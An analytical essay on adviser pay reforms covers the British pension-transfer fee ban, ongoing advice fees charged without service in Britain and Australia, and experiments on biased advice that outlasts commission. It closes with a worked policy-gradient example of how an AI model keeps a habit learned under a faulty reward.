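The share of clients advised to transfer could have risen to 62% even if the advice improved. Once everyone had to pay for advice, people who were merely curious had a good reason to stay away, and firms had a reason to discourage clients who were unlikely to transfer. Suppose that before the ban, 40 of every 100 clients should have transferred, and advisers recommended a transfer to those 40 and to 15 others, a rate of 55%. After the ban, 36 of the 60 poor candidates never seek full advice. If advisers now make no mistakes, they recommend a transfer to 40 of the remaining 64 clients, or 62.5%.

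Abridged advice has a similar effect. By September 2022, 63% of firms in the market offered it. It diverts some poor candidates for a transfer before they reach full advice, which raises the share of the remaining clients who transfer. When Bridger and colleagues included people whom advisers had told to stay after abridged advice, the share with a recommendation to transfer held steady after the ban and later declined. But most people who took abridged advice got an unclear result, and the data do not show how many of them went on to full advice or what advice they received.

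The later fall to 43% is no better evidence that the ban worked. Gilt yields began to rise at the end of 2021, which reduced the sums that schemes offered. According to the same yearly totals, the average value of the pensions on which firms advised fell from about £429,000 in 2021/22 to £194,000 in 2023/24. A client who might have been tempted by the larger offer could sensibly refuse a smaller one, whatever the adviser earned. Bridger and colleagues ended their main analysis in September 2022 for this reason. Timing may also distort the figure, though less, because a client can take advice in one year and transfer in the next.

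The number of transfers fell far more clearly than the rate, and was 31% lower in 2021/22, the first full year under the ban, than in 2019/20. If much of the earlier advice was bad, fewer people were probably harmed. But advisers also saw 39% fewer clients, and some people who would have benefited from a transfer may have gone without advice. Complaints to the FCA suggest some people struggled to find an adviser.

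Fees did not fall as the FCA had forecast. It had expected clients who transferred to pay £2,500 to £3,500 less, because it assumed competition would bring prices down to the cost of the work. Firms' average fee for a client they advised to transfer had risen from about £5,500 to £6,900 in the two years before the ban. It peaked at about £7,300 in March 2022 and ended the period at £7,100, which was lower than before the ban only after adjusting for inflation.

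The average fee for clients advised to stay rose to about £4,000 in late 2021. Clients advised to transfer still paid more, but they tend to have larger pensions, and many firms charge a percentage of the pension's value. The gap could therefore exist without firms breaking the rule. As a percentage of the pension, the two fees moved much closer together. Abridged advice was far cheaper, with a median fee of £500 for a recommendation to stay, and many firms gave it free.

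The share of transferring clients who agreed to ongoing advice fell from about 75% before the announcement to between 60% and 66% afterwards. This is the opposite of the displacement that would have occurred if advisers had made up for the lost contingent fee by signing up more clients for ongoing advice. The new rule on workplace pensions may have contributed to the fall, since a client who moves to a workplace scheme's standard fund has less need of a yearly review, but few clients chose such a scheme. The evaluation has no data on what firms charged for ongoing advice, so firms may have earned more from the clients who did sign up.

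### Suitability after the ban

The FCA's main aim was to stop people from giving up good pensions on bad advice, but it decided not to measure whether the ban had achieved this. It argued that collecting and judging enough client files would burden firms too much, and that even then it might not be able to separate the effect of the initial fee from that of ongoing fees. Its supervisors' reviews suggest that unsuitable advice has become less common. But the supervisors review small numbers of files and deliberately choose risky firms, so the apparent decline could come from a change in which firms they visit.

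The FCA's May 2024 consumer survey found net satisfaction of 68% among people who had transferred in the previous four years. Bridger and colleagues rightly give this little weight. Only 218 people answered, and someone who transferred at 58 may not discover until 80 that the money is running out.

The evaluation's published comparison covers only whether firms left the market, but its data could also have been used to test for realignment among the firms that remained. Firms had reported how many clients they advised to transfer and how many they advised to stay, both before and after the ban, and the researchers knew which firms had used contingent fees. They could have checked whether remaining firms that lost the fee began to recommend transfers less often, compared with those that had never charged it. Differences in who sought advice would still have complicated the result, and it would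 not have shown which recommendations were suitable.

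## Ongoing advice fees charged without a service

The 2013 ban ended trail commission on new investments in Britain. After that, an adviser who wanted a yearly income from a new client had to charge an ongoing fee and provide a service in return. Critics suspected that some advisers took the fee and did little for it. If the ban caused this behaviour, it would be a case of displacement.

### How the yearly fee replaced trail commission

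After the ban, a firm earned nothing from a new client beyond the first year unless the client agreed to pay for ongoing advice. A fee of 0.5% a year fully replaced the lost trail commission.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5862463*, a decision on a complaint, quotes what the wealth manager St. James's Place told its clients about ongoing advice. The company charged 0.5% of the investment each year and deducted the fee from the investment. Clients never had to send a payment, so they could easily go on paying for years without thinking about it.

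In return, most firms promised a suitability review, in which the adviser checks whether the investments still fit the client. In a good review, according to the FCA's *Ongoing financial advice services* (2025), the adviser updates her record of the client's circumstances, goals, attitude to risk and ability to bear losses. She then checks the risk, charges and performance of the investments and tells the client what she recommends. Some firms also promise performance reports or help with transactions. Many of the rules that require a yearly review began only in 2018, so before then a client's rights depended more on the contract.

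### Why most new clients pay it

According to the FCA's 2020 evaluation, firms that offered both one-off and ongoing advice placed more than 90% of new clients in the ongoing service. Most firms said clients had chosen it. Others said a typical client needs continuing help because markets and personal circumstances change. The FCA worried that ongoing advice had become a default and that some clients were paying for something they did not need.

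Interviews with 70 adults for the evaluation partly supported this worry, since most people wanted help with one decision at a time. But they made an exception for managing a portfolio of investments, which many advised clients have. The 90% figure therefore shows how routinely firms sold the service, but not how many clients did not need it.

The evaluation also found that ongoing advice grew from 60% of firms' revenue in 2016 to 70% in 2019. By 2025 the FCA put ongoing services at about 80% of revenue from adviser charges, with around 4 million clients paying for them. The share would have risen even if advisers had not pushed the service harder every year, so the rise alone does not show that they did.

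Suppose a firm opens at the start of 2013 and takes on 20 clients a year, each with £150,000. It charges the average fees from the 2020 evaluation, 2.4% up front and 0.8% a year. Every client signs up for ongoing advice and none leaves.

| Year | Initial fees | Ongoing fees | Ongoing share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £72,000 | £96,000 | 57% |
| 2019 | £72,000 | £168,000 | 70% |
| 2024 | £72,000 | £288,000 | 80% |

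The firm sells the same way throughout, but its ongoing fees grow because each year's new clients join those already paying. The close match with the real figures is partly luck, since real firms lose some clients and had others from before the ban. Still, the growth after 2016 is weak evidence that advisers' conduct was changing. It fits a simpler account, in which firms began signing up nearly every new client soon after the ban and continued to do so.

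The most valuable thing an adviser can sell at the first meeting is the yearly advice service, whichever fund she recommends. Over ten years, a client whose investment stays at £150,000 pays £3,600 for the initial advice and £12,000 for ongoing advice. Advisers told the FCA that they expected most clients to stay in the ongoing service for more than ten years, and most firms lost fewer than 5% of their regular clients to rivals each year.

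Competition did little to tie the price to the work. Services charging 1% and 0.5% a year were so alike that one client might pay twice as much as another for little difference in service. Firms with more clients, or wealthier ones, charged little or no less. One firm said that technology could cut the time needed to prepare a review from six hours to 45 minutes, but a percentage fee does not fall when the work takes less time. The evaluation compared the features of these services but not the quality of the advice, so some of the more expensive ones may have been better in ways it missed.

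Trail commission was also charged yearly, so none of this shows that the ban created the yearly charge. After the ban, the rate rose and advisers had to provide a service in return.

### The 2025 review of whether firms did the work

In February 2024 the FCA asked 22 of the largest advice firms how many of the suitability reviews they had promised over the previous seven years had taken place. The firms reported carrying out about 83%. In another 15% of cases, the client had declined the review or not responded, and in fewer than 2%, the firm had made no attempt. The FCA concluded that the problem did not appear to be systemic, and said that firms would probably owe refunds where they had not tried.

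These figures are strong evidence that advisers did not respond to the ban by charging large numbers of clients without providing a service. They also suggest an improvement on trail commission, which did not oblige firms to review a client's affairs. No one counted how many clients received a review in the trail commission years, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The firms supplied the figures, and they knew they might have to pay refunds for missed reviews. An adviser who sent one letter and heard nothing might record that the client had not responded, while the client might say that the firm had barely tried. The FCA found poor record-keeping at some firms, and a few could not readily supply data for every year. It also warned that the results varied between firms and that the sample was not representative. In 2020, 89% of British advice firms had five advisers or fewer, and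 these small firms may have been better or worse than the largest firms at keeping their promises.

The 15% of clients who declined a review or did not respond matter more than the regulator's conclusion suggests. If all 4 million clients were due one review a year and the whole market resembled the sample, this group would number about 600,000, while firms would make no attempt to review up to 80,000 clients. Unless their firms stopped the fee, the 600,000 would also pay for a review they did not have. The FCA thought refunds less likely in these cases, because the firm had been ready to do the review. But it said that after several years without a review, firms should ask whether the service was still in the client's interest, and it praised firms that stopped collecting the fee.

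The review also checked only whether the meetings happened. A client whose money sits in one diversified fund may need a meeting only every five years but get one every year, and would still count among the 83%. The evidence is therefore much weaker against a milder form of displacement, in which advisers do the promised work but sell it to people who gain little from it. There is some evidence against even that, because fewer pension transfer clients took ongoing advice after the 2020 ban on contingent fees.

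### St. James's Place

One large firm, St. James's Place, expected a much bigger bill than the 2025 figures would suggest. In 2024 it had put aside £425.1 million in its accounts for refunds to clients who had paid for ongoing advice (Baxter, 2026, *SJP's ongoing services review 'progressing at pace' with completion expected this year*). This provision peaked at more than £430 million.

St. James's Place presents the cause as a lack of evidence. Its *A year of strong delivery and execution* (2026) calls the exercise a "historic ongoing service evidence review", and a transcript of its results presentation, AllMind's *Q4 2025 St James's Place PLC Earnings Call*, refers to gaps in the evidence of past service. A gap may mean the adviser never held the client review, or held it but kept no record.

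It can be hard to tell whether a client received the ongoing service she was charged for, as one complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN 5913868*, shows. An investigator found documents showing some contact between the client and her adviser, and signs that some yearly reviews had taken place. But he did not find enough evidence that she had received a full ongoing service since 2014, and he thought the company should refund the charges.

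The provision fell to £272.3 million by the end of 2025, according to Baxter. The company added £109.5 million of the £152.8 million decrease back to profit because it decided it would not need the money. If it made no other changes to the provision, it spent the remaining £43.3 million on refunds and possibly on the cost of the review.

St. James's Place released more of the provision in the first half of 2026. Its *Financial results* (2026) announced a £128.1 million share buy-back, of which £82.8 million came from the provision and £45.3 million was an ordinary buy-back. The after-tax release in 2025 was almost the same, at £82.1 million, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *St James's Place reports record funds under management, higher profits*. If tax took a similar share in 2026, the company released about £110 million before tax in the first half. That would bring the total released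 by mid-2026 to roughly £220 million, about half of what it held in 2024.

These releases don't prove that advisers had done the work. In 2025 the company revised its approach to refunds to reflect new FCA guidance, under which a firm was less likely to owe a refund to a client who had declined a review. A client without a review in 2021 might have counted towards the first estimate but not the second. The company said that experience from running the programme had allowed the release in the second half of 2025, so better information probably explains some of the fall too.

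Even the original provision of £425.1 million was small compared with the ongoing fees. St. James's Place managed £220 billion for its clients at the end of 2025, and 0.5% of that is £1.1 billion a year, so the provision would equal less than five months of fees. The comparison is rough, because not every client pays 0.5% and the company managed less money in earlier years, but it suggests that the company never expected to refund most of what it had charged.

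### The 2026 changes to British reviews

The FCA plans to loosen British rules on ongoing advice. In *CP26/10* (2026), a consultation that ran from March to May, it proposed replacing the yearly suitability review with periodic reviews based on each client's needs, and clarifying what firms should do about clients who do not engage. It also opened a discussion of the trail commission that firms still receive on old business, more than 13 years after the ban.

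The FCA published its final rules, *PS26/27* (2026), on 2 December 2026. They are intended to make it easier for firms to offer different tiers of ongoing advice and take effect on 2 June 2027, according to Wraight's *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (2026). Firms must judge how often a client needs a review based on the client's needs, characteristics and objectives. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* says that if a client complains, the ombudsman will look at how the firm showed it had considered these factors.

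The change could help the client with one diversified fund, who might move to a cheaper tier and see his adviser every three years. It could also let a firm do a third of the work for the same fee. The weak link between price and work in 2020 makes this a concern. Misconduct will also be harder to count, because it is easier to check whether a firm held a promised annual review than whether it was right to let a client wait three years. A repeat of the 2025 review could find that firms had kept nearly all their promises simply because they had promised less.

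### Australia's "fees for no service"

Australian firms refunded far more. ASIC, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, began investigating ongoing advice fees in 2015. In October 2016 it reported systemic failures in the advice businesses of AMP, a large wealth manager, and three of the country's biggest banks, ANZ, Commonwealth Bank (CBA) and National Australia Bank (NAB). Advisers had not provided the ongoing advice customers were paying for, and the institutions had not made sure they did. Some companies that issued investment products had also failed to switch off advice fees for customers who had no adviser.

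By June 2020, six institutions had paid or offered A$1.05 billion for these fees and for bad advice. By the end of 2022 the total had reached A$4.7 billion, including A$4.4 billion for the fees. The first two columns of figures below come from ASIC, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Institution | Paid or offered for fees without service | Customers | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
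| NAB | A$1,380 million | 799,990 | A$1,700 |
| CBA | A$1,116 million | 250,298 | A$4,500 |
| Westpac | A$970 million | 119,080 | A$8,100 |
| AMP | A$637 million | 340,573 | A$1,900 |
| ANZ | A$309 million | 79,643 | A$3,900 |
| Macquarie | A$5 million | 1,105 | A$4,200 |
| Total | A$4,416 million | 1,590,689 | A$2,800 |

The institutions did not all count customers the same way, and some counted a person twice, so the differences between the averages mean little, but the contrast with bad advice is clearer. Five of the institutions paid about 12,000 customers A$270 million in compensation for bad advice, or roughly A$22,600 each. Each of them lost far more than a customer charged fees without a service, but the fees affected so many people that the total was 16 times as large. A small yearly deduction is easy to overlook, and an institution can take it from hundreds of thousands of accounts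 without anyone giving bad advice.

ASIC counted the money that institutions refunded, while the FCA counted the share of promised reviews that took place, so the Australian refunds do not show that advisers there neglected their clients more often than British ones. To compare the two countries, we would also need to know how much the Australian institutions collected in ongoing fees from customers who did receive a service.

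The scandal became one of the main subjects of the Royal Commission into misconduct in Australian banking and finance, a public inquiry led by the former High Court judge Kenneth Hayne. Its final report, published in February 2019, recommended requiring clients to renew ongoing fee arrangements every year. Under such a rule, the fees stop if the client does nothing, whereas in Britain they usually continue. Annual renewal addresses forgotten fees more directly than a duty to offer a review, though clients who value the service may lose it by missing a form.

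The timing of the Australian scandal does not establish displacement, in which advisers who had lost their commission turned to charging fees for services they did not provide. The ban became compulsory in July 2013, and ASIC's compensation totals do not separate fees that institutions charged before that date from those they charged afterwards. Any firm that was already charging such fees in 2012 cannot have started because of the ban. ASIC's separate review of bad advice covered January 2009 to June 2015, so it also combines years before and after the ban.

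Australian firms could also keep their commission under existing arrangements until 2021, so for most of ASIC's investigation they did not need a new fee to replace the trail commission from old customers. The ban may have led some firms to charge new customers ongoing fees for services they were not equipped to provide. To test this, researchers would need to know when each customer began to pay, and whether those who joined after July 2013 were more likely to receive no service.

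The problem continued after the refunds. *ASIC confirms fees for no service still problematic issue* (Dew, 2024) reports that ASIC told a Senate committee in February 2024 that fees for no service were still an issue and that it had investigated several alleged cases. An adviser who neglects a client while still collecting the fee is responding to an incentive, because she saves time and loses no money. Her conduct therefore cannot show whether advisers keep old habits after those habits stop paying.

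## Why biased advice can outlast the bonus: experiments and advisers' own records

To test whether biased advice outlasts a bonus, researchers have to remove the payment completely and watch what the same people recommend next. Real advisers nearly always have other income that depends on their advice, so the cleanest test comes from a laboratory.

### A bonus that stops

In *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, Chen and Gesche (2016) assigned some subjects to be advisers and others to be clients. Each adviser saw three gambles, ranging from A, the riskiest, to C, the safest. Chen and Gesche designed A so that only people who enjoy risk should prefer it. Only the advisers knew how much each gamble could pay and how likely each outcome was, so the clients had to rely on their advice.

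The advisers first recommended a gamble to a client. One group could earn a small bonus by recommending gamble A, while a control group had no bonus. Each adviser then chose a gamble for herself and finally recommended one to a new client, with no bonus for either decision. *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche's summary for an Oxford law blog, gives the share of advisers who picked A in each decision.

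| Decision | Group offered the bonus | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| First client | More than half | Almost none |
| Own choice, no bonus | Almost three times the control group's share | Just under 10% |
| Second client, no bonus | 30% | Almost none |

Suppose that 55 of every 100 advisers recommended A for the bonus, and that they included the 30 who recommended it to the second client. Then 25 stopped recommending A as soon as the bonus ended, and 30 continued. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, where only current pay matters, nearly all 55 would have stopped.

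### Protecting one's self-image

Chen and Gesche think people dislike seeing themselves as corruptible. An adviser who recommended A for the bonus can tell herself she thought it was a good gamble. If she then picks B when there is no bonus, she can no longer believe this. So she persuades herself that A is attractive, chooses it, and recommends it to the next client with a clear conscience.

Economists call this self-signalling, because she judges her own character from her choices, as an outsider would. Suppose that 10 of 100 advisers recommend A because they like it and 45 do so for the bonus. Judging only by that recommendation, the chance that an adviser who chose A is sincere is 10 in 55, or 18%. If she switches when the bonus ends, the chance falls to zero. If the 10 who like A and 20 of the other 45 keep recommending it, the chance for each of them rises to 10 in 30, or 33%. She will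 repeat the bad advice if this better opinion of herself matters more to her than the harm of choosing a worse gamble.

The choices advisers made for themselves are important evidence for this account. An adviser loses nothing by repeating a recommendation, so she might do it out of laziness. But when she chooses A for herself, she takes a risk with her own earnings that she would probably have avoided otherwise.

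But the experiment leaves other explanations open. An adviser who has thought up reasons to recommend A may find them convincing even if she never worries about whether she is corruptible. She also chose for herself before advising the second client, so she may have recommended A to him because she had just picked it.

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to isolating self-deception. Advisers recommended one of two investments, only one of which paid them a commission. Some knew about the commission before they compared the investments, while others found out afterwards. The commission was the same for both groups, but advisers who knew from the start gave more biased advice. Those who had already judged the investments found it harder to convince themselves that the one with the commission was better.

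This experiment is about how bias starts, not whether it outlasts the payment. It is still relevant to the British ban because advisers who had sold investment bonds for years had usually learned about them while earning commission on them. The commission may have influenced their opinion of bonds from the start.

Chen and Gesche suggest, based on their result, that the Retail Distribution Review might take considerable time to work, since advisers had earned commission for many years. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that 30% of British advisers behaved like its subjects. It included only one client after the bonus ended, so it cannot show whether the bias would have faded by the tenth client. The subjects also didn't have to fear complaints or a regulator's review of their files.

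A real adviser has much more past advice to defend than Chen and Gesche's subjects did, which could make changing her mind more painful. But the British reform also gave her a respectable reason to change. She had to pass new exams and could choose from new share classes, so she could tell herself that she had learned something or that the products had improved. The subjects had no such excuse, so the experiment may overstate how much biased advice persists.

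An adviser may also worry about what her clients will think. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, model an expert who gradually learns more as she repeatedly advises a public that doesn't know whether she is biased. People suspect that she is biased if she repeats her advice and that she knows little if she revises it. An adviser who told a client to buy a bond in 2012 and would now like to recommend a tracker fund faces the same difficulty. Unlike self-image, this concern gives her no reason to repeat the old advice to a client she has never met, so it cannot explain what Chen and Gesche found.

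### Agreeing with the client

Some bias may survive a commission ban because commission was not its only cause. In *Do we advise as one likes?*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 346 people at Zhejiang University in China to test whether advisers shift their advice towards what their clients already think.

Each participant acted as an adviser and saw photographs of 66 properties, each with a price 20% above or below the true one. She said whether the true price was higher or lower, and recommended how much the client should bet on that answer. She advised on all the properties without knowing the client's opinion, then advised on most of them again after seeing it. The client was fictitious, and Luo and colleagues had him disagree with her earlier judgement half the time.

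In the first experiment, advisers expected a bonus that depended on how highly the client rated them. In the second, they earned more for accurate advice. The table shows how a client's disagreement, compared with agreement, affected the odds that an adviser would reverse her earlier judgement. The ratios are calculated from Luo and colleagues' estimates.

| Bonus depends on | Client is right | Client is wrong |
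|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 9.6 times the odds | 3.9 times the odds |
| Accuracy | 6.4 times the odds | 2.3 times the odds |

Advisers who earned more for accuracy deferred to clients less, but they still tended to abandon correct advice when the client disagreed. The two experiments used different people, so the change in pay may not explain the whole difference in their results.

At least part of the advisers' agreement with clients was meant to please a particular person. Advisers didn't know the true price, so they could also have changed their judgements because they sensibly gave some weight to a second opinion. To test this, Luo and colleagues had the advisers in the second experiment judge the properties a third time, without seeing any opinions. Some believed they were advising the same client again, and others that they had a new one. If advisers had treated the client's opinion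 only as information, they should have been equally likely to keep their changed judgements in both cases. But the odds that an adviser kept a judgement she had changed to match the first client were about 39% lower when she was advising someone new.

In the third experiment, the client accepted or rejected each piece of advice. Acceptance earned the adviser nothing, because her pay depended on her own performance. For part of the session the client accepted 70% of the advice that matched his opinion and 30% of the advice that didn't, and for another part he did the reverse. Advisers adapted only a little. The odds that they would agree with him were about 17% lower when he preferred disagreement, and 67 of the 111 advisers agreed with him less often in that part.

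Luo and colleagues explain this slow response with a model in which the adviser learns from each reaction. In the best-fitting version, she learned much more from an acceptance when she had agreed with the client than when she had disagreed, and she learned less from a rejection when she had agreed. An adviser who learns this way will keep agreeing with clients long after it has stopped pleasing them. In the fourth experiment, where clients rarely accepted any advice, the evidence for this lopsided learning is weaker because a simpler model without it fitted almost as well.

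The participants in the first three experiments were about 22 years old on average and knew little about property prices, so professional advisers might be more willing to contradict a client. But professionals have more to lose, and a commission ban may make them value the client's approval more, because the client now pays them directly. Many pension transfer clients, for example, already wanted the money, and an adviser could have told them what they wanted to hear even if she had never earned commission.

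### Advisers who buy what they recommend

In the laboratory, advisers repeat advice that they would not have given without the bonus, but many real advisers seem to have believed in their advice all along. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) studied two Canadian firms whose advisers earned commission on the funds they sold and could recommend funds from any company. Its records cover 1999 to 2013 and include the personal investments of 3,276 advisers and those of 488,263 clients.

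The advisers' own funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for their clients' funds. This suggests that the advisers did not recommend expensive funds only for the commission, since they would then have bought cheaper ones for themselves. Both groups preferred actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments, and tended to buy funds that had recently done well. After costs and an adjustment for risk, both earned about 3% a year less than the market benchmarks, or about C$1,660 a year less on the average client's account of C$55,300.

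Advisers also earned commission on their own purchases, which made expensive funds somewhat cheaper for them. Even after Linnainmaa and colleagues allowed for this, the difference in performance between advisers and clients ranged from −0.05 to +0.21 percentage points a year.

Individual advisers also invested like their own clients. An adviser who chased past returns in her own account tended to have clients who did the same, and they often bought the same fund in the same month. To check that advisers were influencing clients, and not just attracting like-minded people, Linnainmaa and colleagues looked at clients who had to change adviser because the old one had died or retired. They confirmed that the adviser affected how the client invested.

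An adviser could have bought expensive funds herself to make her sales pitch more convincing. Several findings count against this:

- Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if she chose to show it to them.
- Advisers with large portfolios, who would have lost the most by keeping up a pretence, invested even more like their clients than other advisers did.
- Where an adviser's purchases differed from her clients', she tended to choose funds with higher charges and more risk specific to the fund. The average adviser would have earned more by copying her clients.
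- Advisers who left the industry went on buying expensive, actively managed funds.

The last finding is the closest any of these field records comes to showing persistence, because a former adviser has no commission to earn and no clients to impress. But the researchers could see an adviser's personal portfolio only if she held it at her own firm. A former adviser who lost faith in expensive funds and moved her savings to a cheap online broker would have disappeared from the data.

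Linnainmaa and colleagues also found no systematic change in how advisers invested from before they joined the industry to when they left it. If selling expensive funds on commission had gradually persuaded advisers that these funds were good, their own investments should have become more expensive after they started work. Instead, they seem to have arrived with the same mistaken ideas as many ordinary investors and passed them on to clients. So Chen and Gesche's mechanism probably explains little of what happened at these two firms.

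Unlike the Canadian advisers, experts in other fields do not always share their clients' mistakes. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite Levitt and Syverson (2008), who found that American estate agents leave their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more. These agents evidently know that waiting brings a higher price, so a change in their pay could improve their advice at once. Pharmacists and chefs are less likely than other shoppers to buy well-known brands when a cheaper equivalent is available.

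Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) reported in *Costly Financial Advice*, an earlier version of the study, that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, so mistaken belief was not the only problem even in Canada. The researchers also do not claim that advisers at other firms or in other countries are equally sincere.

### Why a mistaken belief survives a change in pay

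An adviser who thinks an active fund will beat a tracker will keep recommending it after the commission is gone. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that improving such advisers' recommendations "would require changing their beliefs", and that bans may reduce the cost of advice by less than policymakers hope.

Experience corrects this kind of belief very slowly. Suppose that an active fund earns 1% a year less than a tracker on average, and that the gap between them varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the active fund will still win in about 42 years out of 100. The average gap over T years has a standard error of 5/√T, and a common test for ruling out luck requires the gap to be at least twice as large as its standard error. That takes

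T = (2 × 5 / 1)² = 100 years

Even a shortfall of 3% a year, similar to the one in Canada, would take about 11 years to establish this way. An adviser can learn faster by reading research that pools thousands of funds, but neutral pay gives her no particular reason to look for it.

The Canadian evidence does not fit everything that happened in Britain. If most British advisers had sincerely believed in investment bonds, sales should not have fallen so much, even after allowing for the banks' withdrawal from advice. But an adviser can hold different views about different products. She may have sold bonds mainly for the commission, and stopped when the commission ended, while sincerely believing that a good fund manager beats the index.

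Cross-country evidence on household returns seems at first to count against the idea that biased advice persists after a commission ban. Sebastian and colleagues, whose estimate of the gain from bans looked too large to be credible, used 568 yearly observations from 38 countries. Their regression excludes cash and bank deposits, and allows for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in the same year, such as the 2008 crash. Bans were associated with annual returns 1.7 percentage points higher, or 1.2 points after adjusting for factors such as education. In Europe, the figures were 2.1 and 1.7 points. If advisers had carried on as before, a ban should not have raised returns nearly this much.

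But whatever the size of the estimate, the method is poorly suited to detecting whether biased advice persists after a ban. Only six of the countries had a ban, and the Finnish and Norwegian bans concerned insurance brokers. Sebastian and colleagues date Australia's ban to 2019, although it became compulsory in 2013, so they count several years with a ban as years without one. They also estimate a single average effect for all the years after a ban. If advisers' old habits fade slowly, the gain should start small and grow as advisers retire or learn, and only year-by-year estimates could show that.

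### Who stays in the profession

Bad advice can also persist because of which advisers stay in business. Under commission, an adviser who believes in cheap funds earns less than one who believes in expensive ones, though both are equally honest. Sebastian and colleagues repeat an argument by Jong (2017) that the higher earner can spend more on marketing, offices and staff, and so drives the other out of business. Eventually, most of the remaining advisers will sincerely prefer expensive products. A commission ban at that point would end their income advantage but would not replace them.

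The Canadian firms had the conditions for this kind of selection. Their advisers were franchisees who earned commission and no salary, and the firms did little to screen them beyond checking their licences. Linnainmaa and colleagues calculate that 98.9% of advisers with more than 100 clients stayed in business from one year to the next, compared with 81.2% of those with five clients or fewer. At those rates, about 95% of the first group would still be working after five years, but only about 35% of the second. The study does not show that advisers who preferred cheap funds attracted fewer clients, so selection remains a possibility.

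Where firms do hire and pay their advisers, Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that the conflict of interest may lie with the firm. A firm that profits from expensive funds could hire people who already believe in them. Those advisers would recommend the funds without a bonus, so a regulator who examined individual pay would find nothing wrong. The British ban on payments from providers to advice firms removes part of this motive, but a firm that runs its own funds still has it.

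Egan, Matvos and Seru found that American advisers who commit misconduct often stay at their firm or elsewhere in the industry, which suggests that employers do not reliably remove bad advisers. Misconduct may also spread between colleagues. In *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018), Dimmock, Gerken and Graham studied mergers between advice firms, because a merger gives advisers new colleagues they did not choose. Advisers were more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a record of it.

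These findings are only indirect evidence of persistence. Misconduct usually means breaking a rule, but an adviser can recommend an expensive fund without breaking one. American advisers could also still earn commission, so repeat offenders may have been responding to the same incentive. Still, the findings suggest that a regulator cannot rely on the departure of bad advisers to improve advice. If firms rehire people with bad records, those people may continue at a new employer. This may have happened when high-risk British firms stopped advising on pension transfers but kept their other business.

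### Matching the remedy to the cause

An adviser who still recommends unsuitable bonds under neutral pay may be protecting her self-image, may sincerely believe in bonds, or may work at a firm that selects and encourages people who sell them. A regulator could see the same sales figures in all three cases but would need to respond differently to each.

If self-image is the cause, the adviser needs a way to change her advice without admitting that the old advice was corrupt. A firm could ask a colleague with no stake in the original recommendation to review it. A regulator could present new rules as a response to new products or evidence, not as an accusation. Demanding that advisers justify their old recommendations might make matters worse, particularly if admitting fault could lead to a compensation claim. Gneezy and colleagues' result also suggests that advisers should assess products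 before they know what each one pays, or use research by people whose pay doesn't depend on the answer.

New recruits should be free of this bias, since Chen and Gesche's control group almost never recommended the risky gamble. But relying on turnover would be slow. Suppose 30% of advisers persist in biased advice, and each year 5% of them leave and unbiased newcomers replace them. If none of those who stay change their minds, 18% of advisers will still be biased after ten years.

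When advisers sincerely hold mistaken beliefs, even that slow improvement may not happen. The Canadian advisers invested in much the same way before they joined the industry, so their successors may well arrive with the same ideas. Training is a better remedy in this case, provided it covers the evidence on costs and active management as well as product features. For some advisers, Britain's higher qualification requirements may therefore have mattered more than its ban. A firm can also limit the damage by restricting its advisers to a list of suitable low-cost funds, even if their beliefs don't change. This works only if the firm itself has no reason to favour expensive funds.

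If the cause is selection by employers, regulators need to act against firms. They can check whom a firm hires, require it to pass on an adviser's disciplinary record when she moves, and look for groups of colleagues with similar complaints. Comparing advisers within and between firms may help tell this cause from the others. If firm culture is the main cause, advisers at one firm should resemble each other and differ from those at its competitors. In the Canadian records, however, advisers at the same firm differed a good deal from one another, and which adviser clients had explained more about how they invested than their own age, income or risk tolerance.

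The evidence for the three causes is uneven. Experiments in which participants played advisers support the self-image explanation, while the evidence for sincere belief comes from the savings of thousands of real advisers. No study has yet followed individual advisers' recommendations and personal investments through a commission ban. Such a study would show how many advisers changed their advice and whether those who didn't still believed in it.

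## How a training reward differs from a commission

An adviser knows about her commission in advance, wants the money, and can change her advice on the day she hears that the commission has stopped. She may still keep recommending bonds because she is protecting her self-image or sincerely believes in them. An AI model can keep its old behaviour for a simpler reason. It may have no information about its reward, which the training program uses to adjust the model's parameters, the millions or billions of values that determine what it does. If the developer removes the reward, the adjustments stop, but the model keeps those already made.

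### Why a neutral reward leaves a habit in place

Suppose a model recommends either A, an investment bond, or B, a tracker fund. One adjustable number, θ, sets the probability p that it recommends A:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

When θ is 0, the model is equally likely to recommend either. At about 2.9 it recommends the bond 95% of the time, and at about 6.9, 99.9% of the time. If the two recommendations earn rewards r_A and r_B, the average reward is p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B. Training moves θ in whichever direction raises this average, by an amount proportional to the gradient, which is the rate at which the average changes with θ. Since p itself changes at the rate p(1 − p),

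expected gradient = p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the case with any number of options. Each option has a number that rises when the option's reward is above the average and falls when it is below. The change is larger when the reward is further from the average and when the model picks the option more often.

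Suppose a faulty reward has favoured bonds until p has reached 0.95, and the developer then makes the two rewards equal, much as the British ban made advisers' pay equal across products. The expected gradient is then zero, so p stays at 0.95, though individual updates may still move it up or down by chance. Inderst and Ottaviani's adviser would change her advice at once, because she is still worse off if she gives a bad recommendation. Nothing else in the AI model's training favours B in this example, so the developer has to give B the higher reward.

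Even then, a firmly learned habit changes slowly. The table shows what happens if B now earns 1 more than A and each update moves θ by a tenth of the expected gradient.

| Probability of recommending A | Size of expected gradient | Updates until A and B are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | about 250 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 1,080 |
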